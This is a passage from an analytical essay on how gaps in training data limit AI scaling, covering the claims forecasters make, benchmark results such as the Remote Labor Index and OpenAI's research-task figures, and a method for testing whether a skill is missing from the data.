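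Recordings also contain only the choices people made. In Physical Intelligence's data, robots moved food from a fridge to a microwave and never the other way. Models before π0.7 struggled to put the food back in the fridge because their training had always paired that scene with the opposite movement. More recordings of the usual direction would only have strengthened that association. π0.7 did better, but on this task it depended on a second model, trained on images from the web, that generated pictures of the intended result.

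Adding recordings of mixed quality can make a model worse. The π0.7 team sorted its laundry recordings by speed and neatness, then trained models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of them. Without quality labels, performance could fall as the dataset grew, but with them it kept improving. The labels told the model what kind of example it was learning from, much as knowing the mention rates helps a reader of banana captions.

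Much work never reaches a dataset. Lawyers can't hand over confidential conversations with clients, hospitals have to protect patients, and factories don't want competitors to see their methods. The companies that collect expert data are secretive too. Katya's managers called the developer only "the client" and didn't tell her what the project was for. Paying more would persuade some people to be recorded, but paying a doctor doesn't secure the patient's consent.

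Developers can fill some gaps with data from a model or simulator. NVIDIA had not recorded a person controlling a robot through 12 new actions, but it used a model to generate examples of robots performing each one and trained its GR00T N1.5 robot model on them. GR00T N1.5 succeeded at 38.3% of those tasks, compared with 13.1% for the previous version. The generator could combine what it had learned from other videos, much as a language model can work out a consequence of facts it has read.

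But these generated examples, like captions that a model writes for its own training, can add only observations that appear in the generator's training data or follow from it. A simulator has the same limitation, because it includes only the physics its builders put in. For example, a robot that practises on simulated jars will encounter a sticky lid only if someone included sticky lids in the simulation.

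## What this means for scaling claims and forecasts

If a company's robots fail on sticky lids, it can add sticky lids to its simulator once somebody notices the problem. A forecast that its robots will soon open any jar is therefore partly a forecast that people will keep finding such gaps in the simulator and paying to fill them. Forecasts about language models depend on the same kind of work, though forecasters don't always mention it.

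Someone who says that scaling will keep working may mean any of four things:

- Models will keep getting better at predicting text.
- Models will keep getting higher test scores.
- More text from the same sources will be enough for *general competence*, the ability to do most of the work that people do on computers.
- The AI industry will achieve general competence somehow, using any data it can collect.

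### Better prediction

Models can keep getting better at predicting text that leaves information out, since even an ideal predictor would reproduce the omissions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports the company's progress in *log-perplexity*, or loss per token. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. The drop from 0.99 to 0.8 is roughly the difference between choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens and choosing among 2.2.

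Pachocki argues that new abilities appear as this number falls. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and he expects further surprises between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He acknowledges that the measure doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about, and that nobody knows how low it can go. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score doesn't prove accuracy.

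OpenAI measures this loss on its own internal code, so a lower loss means a model is better at predicting what the company's programmers write. Predicting that code doesn't require information about a design they discussed over lunch and rejected, unless the discussion affected the code. Solving open problems in mathematics doesn't require such information either.

### Higher test scores

Test scores can also rise predictably. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted this formula to 12 common tests:

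−log(Q) = A/C^α

Q is a model's accuracy, adjusted on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero. C is the computing power used in training, and A and α are constants for each test. The team fitted the formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. The predictions were off by about two percentage points on average.

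As C grows, Q approaches 1, so under the formula enough computing power would bring a perfect score. The researchers make an exception for ambiguous or wrongly marked questions. Questions whose answers the training data doesn't determine would be another exception.

Few tests contain many such questions, because tests have filters too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam points out that mechanically graded tests favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work. According to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, a review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI found that nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data. If a test leaves out the same things as the training text, a model can approach a perfect score without learning any of them.

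High scores also don't guarantee that a model will use what it knows. The same article reports that the best models reached 93% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 81.2% for human experts. But when the company Opper asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, 42 said to walk.

### More text from the same sources

The omission argument is strongest against the claim that more text from the same sources will be enough, because if two possible worlds would produce the same text, collecting more of it can't show which one we live in.

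Still, nobody needs to know everything to be competent. General rules leave many traces in text, and a model that has learned them may need few of the particular facts that people leave out. How much the missing information matters depends on how much of a job consists of those facts.

Dwarkesh Patel thinks small tasks that depend on local details make up a great deal of most jobs. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel replies that the training would have to suit the way her laboratory prepares its slides, and that the next small task would need its own training. A larger collection of biology papers would contain more about macrophages but probably nothing about the peculiarities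 of her laboratory's slides.

### Any data the industry can collect

A developer who can collect any kind of data could film the biologist at work or pay her to label the dots. Missing information then rarely makes general competence impossible, except in cases such as knowledge that was lost when the last person who had it died. The remaining obstacle is the money and time needed to collect the data.

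The cost of automation depends heavily on how well models learn after their main training. A biologist who joins a laboratory doesn't know its slides, but she asks a colleague, looks at some examples and is soon useful. If a model could do the same, developers wouldn't have to collect data from every laboratory in advance. If every small skill needs thousands of labelled examples, automating many of them will cost more than it saves.

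The slowest part of the work limits the speed. *Amdahl's law* gives the overall gain when only a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does half of a project 100 times faster, but the other half is still spent waiting for patients to recover, the whole project goes only about twice as fast. If AI speeds up 90% of the project that much, the whole project goes about nine times as fast. A forecast for a field such as medicine therefore needs an estimate of how much of the work is spent waiting for information that nobody has yet.

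### What past progress combines

Graphs of AI progress combine the effect of more computing power with the effects of better data and training methods. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Patel's website, tries to separate two of these influences. The researchers took one published model design and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models using different combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests.

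Models trained on the 2025 text needed one-twelfth as much computing power to reach a given score as models trained on the 2019 text. The newer model design reduced the requirement by a factor of 3.7. Most of the text collections were selected from the same web crawl, so much of the gain came from choosing text better rather than from recording new information.

One collection, the Pile, added scientific papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, but it did much worse than the 2019 collection of web pages. The researchers think most of this material didn't help with the tests, which mainly use ordinary web English. Filling a gap in the data may therefore have no visible effect unless a test depends on what was missing.

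Other researchers divide the credit differently. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from the research group MIT FutureTech, attributes most of the past decade's gains in training efficiency to innovations that help more as computing power grows. The experiment on Patel's website was too small to capture many of these innovations. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data has mattered far more than most improvements in algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts both better data and better algorithms as software progress, which it defines as needing less computing power to reach a given level of ability.

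That definition works well for better selection of text, but not for facts that the old text doesn't determine. If no amount of computing power could teach a model about a laboratory's slides from the old data, the benefit of adding labelled slides can't be measured as computing power saved. A forecast based only on average efficiency gains would not distinguish data that saves computing power from data that lets a model learn something it couldn't learn before.

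Progress since 2023 is even harder to attribute. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar log-perplexity despite being released almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reasoning and from training after the text-prediction stage. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens and may not have corrected for that. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5 used less computing power for text-prediction training than the model before it.

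Log-perplexity began to fall again with GPT-5.3. A line through test scores from 2019 to 2026 therefore spans periods when progress had different causes. Anyone who extends it assumes that companies will keep finding new methods, buying expert answers and building tasks for models to practise on. Patel complains that people use the reliable trend in text prediction to justify optimism about reinforcement learning, which has no comparable public trend.

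### How to separate the amount of data from the kind

A developer could measure the effect of more data by keeping the mix fixed and changing only the amount. In their main experiments, Krajewski and colleagues trained every model on the same mix of 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics, but they increased model size along with the amount of data. The resulting formula predicts the effect of scaling with that mix, which already includes material useful for the code and mathematics tests.

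Changing the mix of training data can change how quickly a model improves with more data. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) compared how well models trained with and without a source of code predicted the solutions to programming problems. Without the code, more data still helped, but the exponent that describes its benefit fell from 0.45 to 0.18. With those exponents, halving the part of the error due to limited data would take 4.7 times as much data with code in the mix, and 47 times as much without it.

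Researchers have not settled whether the kind of data always affects the rate of improvement. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) cites one theoretical model in which a better mix lowers the error by a constant factor but leaves the exponent unchanged. The paper uses a simplified mathematical setting to work out when a better mix does improve the exponent.

To test whether scaling can teach a skill that text leaves out, a developer could train two series of models, each on 10 billion, 100 billion and a trillion tokens. One series would train only on ordinary text. For the other, the developer would replace 1% of the text at every size with data collected to teach the skill. The developer would then test both series, without further training, on questions written after the data was collected.

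If the models trained on ordinary text approached the level of skilled people, the traces in that text would be enough to learn the skill. If they stayed flat, as the captioning models did on spatial relations, while the models given extra data improved, learning the skill would require that data. If both improved at different rates, the developer could calculate how much ordinary text would produce the same improvement as the extra data.

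### What forecasters expect

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly and unevenly, as earlier technologies did. They expect unwritten knowledge inside organisations to be one cause of delay. In slides for a talk of the same title, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them, and warns that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful. On this view, a model could have the necessary abilities years before most companies reorganise their work around it.

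Patel also expects delay, but he attributes it to abilities the models lack. He thinks people use slow adoption as an excuse for those gaps. In his view, an AI that learned as people do could read a company's messages and documents in minutes and would be easier to take on than a new employee. In December 2025, he expected systems able to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs within "the next decade or two".

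A company could test which explanation fits its case by giving a model and a new employee the same documents and letting both ask colleagues questions. If the employee became useful and the model didn't, Patel would be right about the cause. If the model did well in the trial and the company still took years to adopt it, the obstacle would be the kind Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

Others expect AI to supply what is missing. Silver and Sutton think agents will get it from experience. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rush of fundamental advances in text prediction as early as 2027.

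Such advances could help models find weaker traces or learn from fewer examples. Automated researchers could also select training text faster. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* cites Ryan Greenblatt, who notes that they could try different collections and see which works best. But better methods can't replace observations nobody has made, such as how patients are doing five years after a new treatment.

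Patel finds it implausible that an automated researcher could discover how to learn from experience when it can't do so as well as a child. AI's recent discoveries in mathematics make this objection weaker than it was in 2025, though a proposed learning method takes longer to check than a proof.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan describe how their team tested agents on research without a clear answer to check. The team gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The papers' original authors rejected both results.

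The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They also had AI programs review their work. These programs found many of the faults that the experts later raised, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents had at least some of the standards researchers use to judge a paper, but failed to act on them.

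The experts knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are too few to measure a success rate. The researchers also acknowledge that their known scepticism could have influenced the study.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that professionals have completed, including animations, floor plans and games. An agent receives a written brief and the files it needs. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

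In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. These were mostly cheap projects, together worth about 1.2% of the total price. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the model scored 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for the previous version and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

This is evidence that models can meet some unwritten standards. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed grading criteria, but found that work could satisfy them and still fall short of professional quality, especially in design, so they switched to an overall judgement. To pass, an agent has to satisfy expectations that the brief doesn't fully state.

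It is unclear how much of the improvement came from better judgement. When the team reviewed about 400 evaluations of the 2025 agents, it found corrupted files in 17.6% of the work, missing or cut-off parts in 35.7% and poor quality in 45.6%. Some work had more than one of these problems. An agent could therefore raise its score considerably just by delivering complete files that open. The overall scores also don't show whether the gains came from more computing power, better data or practice on similar tasks.

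The index leaves out much of the unwritten knowledge that a job requires. Each brief came from the professional who had already completed the project, and the team followed up when material was missing. But real clients often discover what they want only when they see a draft. The team also excluded projects that involved talking to the client, working in a group, or waiting for results to appear. A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't show whether an agent would know what to ask or whom to ask.

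The result counts against forecasts that treated the 2025 score as a lasting limit. At least for projects with a complete brief, it is also hard to reconcile with Patel's remark that models were quickly becoming more impressive but only slowly becoming more useful. It doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, because the index measures what agents can do, not whether clients hire them.

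### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, estimates how often agents complete researchers' tasks without further help. Its figures come from work inside a company, where instructions are less tidy. The table adds two of these figures, taken from a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

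| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Models did better at monitoring runs than at writing code, but this ranking can't show how much unwritten knowledge matters. If it were the main obstacle, one might expect the opposite order, because noticing that a run looks wrong can take experience, whereas models have read a lot of code. However, monitoring may consist mostly of comparing numbers with known limits, and code that serves millions of users may depend on undocumented quirks of the company's machines. The tasks also differ in length and difficulty.

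Researchers' own accounts are more direct evidence. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), some said that agents still lacked "research taste". They credited people with every central idea that they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

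Between March and October, the success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Suppose agents complete 70% of routine tasks and 10% of unusual ones. If the share of routine tasks rises from 20% to 60%, the overall success rate rises from 22% to 46%, even though the agents haven't improved at either kind. The overall rate can also fall while agents improve, if researchers respond to the improvement by giving them harder work.

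Naam compares the company's figures with forecasts based on tests by METR, which measures the length of a task AI can complete by how long a person would take to do it. He estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, and agents at Google on tasks of about nine minutes. The task lengths extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

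Unwritten knowledge may explain part of this gap. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Some of the expert's advantage comes from things nobody has written down, such as which part of a program tends to break, but some comes from practice and from documents the expert has already read. After Naam's adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, even the full factor of ten would leave OpenAI's tasks about three times shorter than the extrapolation.

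### Checking a claim that a skill is "not in the data"

Suppose someone predicts that AI won't be able to identify macrophages on the biologist's slides by the end of 2027 because the data doesn't contain the necessary knowledge. A forecaster can restate this as a claim that evidence could refute.

Assessing a scaling claim starts with identifying the filter. The biologist may be unable to describe what she sees, which is a perceptual filter, and journals mostly publish clear images, which is an institutional one. Neither has destroyed the information, because she can still label a dot when asked and the slides still exist.

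The next step is to look for traces of the missing information in other sources. Published images show what typical macrophages look like, and the laboratory's written procedures may explain why some specks of dirt resemble them. Old records may give the number of macrophages on each slide, but a total is weaker evidence than a label on each dot, because a model could get the number right while choosing the wrong dots.

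The next question is whether anyone can verify the answers. A stain that attaches to a protein common in macrophages would provide a check independent of the biologist's opinion, though stains can also give wrong results. Without one, a model trained on her labels could learn her errors and still appear perfect.

If labelling a dot takes ten seconds, labelling 1,000 dots takes about 2.8 hours and costs about $310 at $111 an hour, the average that Mercor pays its experts. Two days of an engineer's time, at an assumed $800 a day, bring the total to about $1,900. If the resulting program saves the biologist 20 minutes a week, it takes about a year to pay for itself, and the laboratory might change its procedure before then. But if a model could learn from 20 labelled dots in a prompt, the labels would cost about $6. The forecast therefore depends mainly on how many examples a model will need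 in 2027.

Finally, the forecaster should choose a test and a pass mark before seeing any results. The laboratory could set aside 200 dots from new slides, half of them macrophages according to the stain. It would test a model with no examples from the laboratory and again with 20, and give the same 20 to a biologist from elsewhere. If the model matched the laboratory's own biologist without any examples, the claim that the knowledge was not in the data would be wrong. If it matched the visiting biologist only after seeing the 20, the knowledge had been missing, but a few examples were enough to supply it. If it still did badly after training on all 1,000, the forecaster should look for another cause, such as blurred images or a weak model.

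With 200 dots, a score near 90% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the test can distinguish 90% from 80% but not from 92%. The laboratory should keep the slides and answers private, because a later model might otherwise pass by having trained on them.
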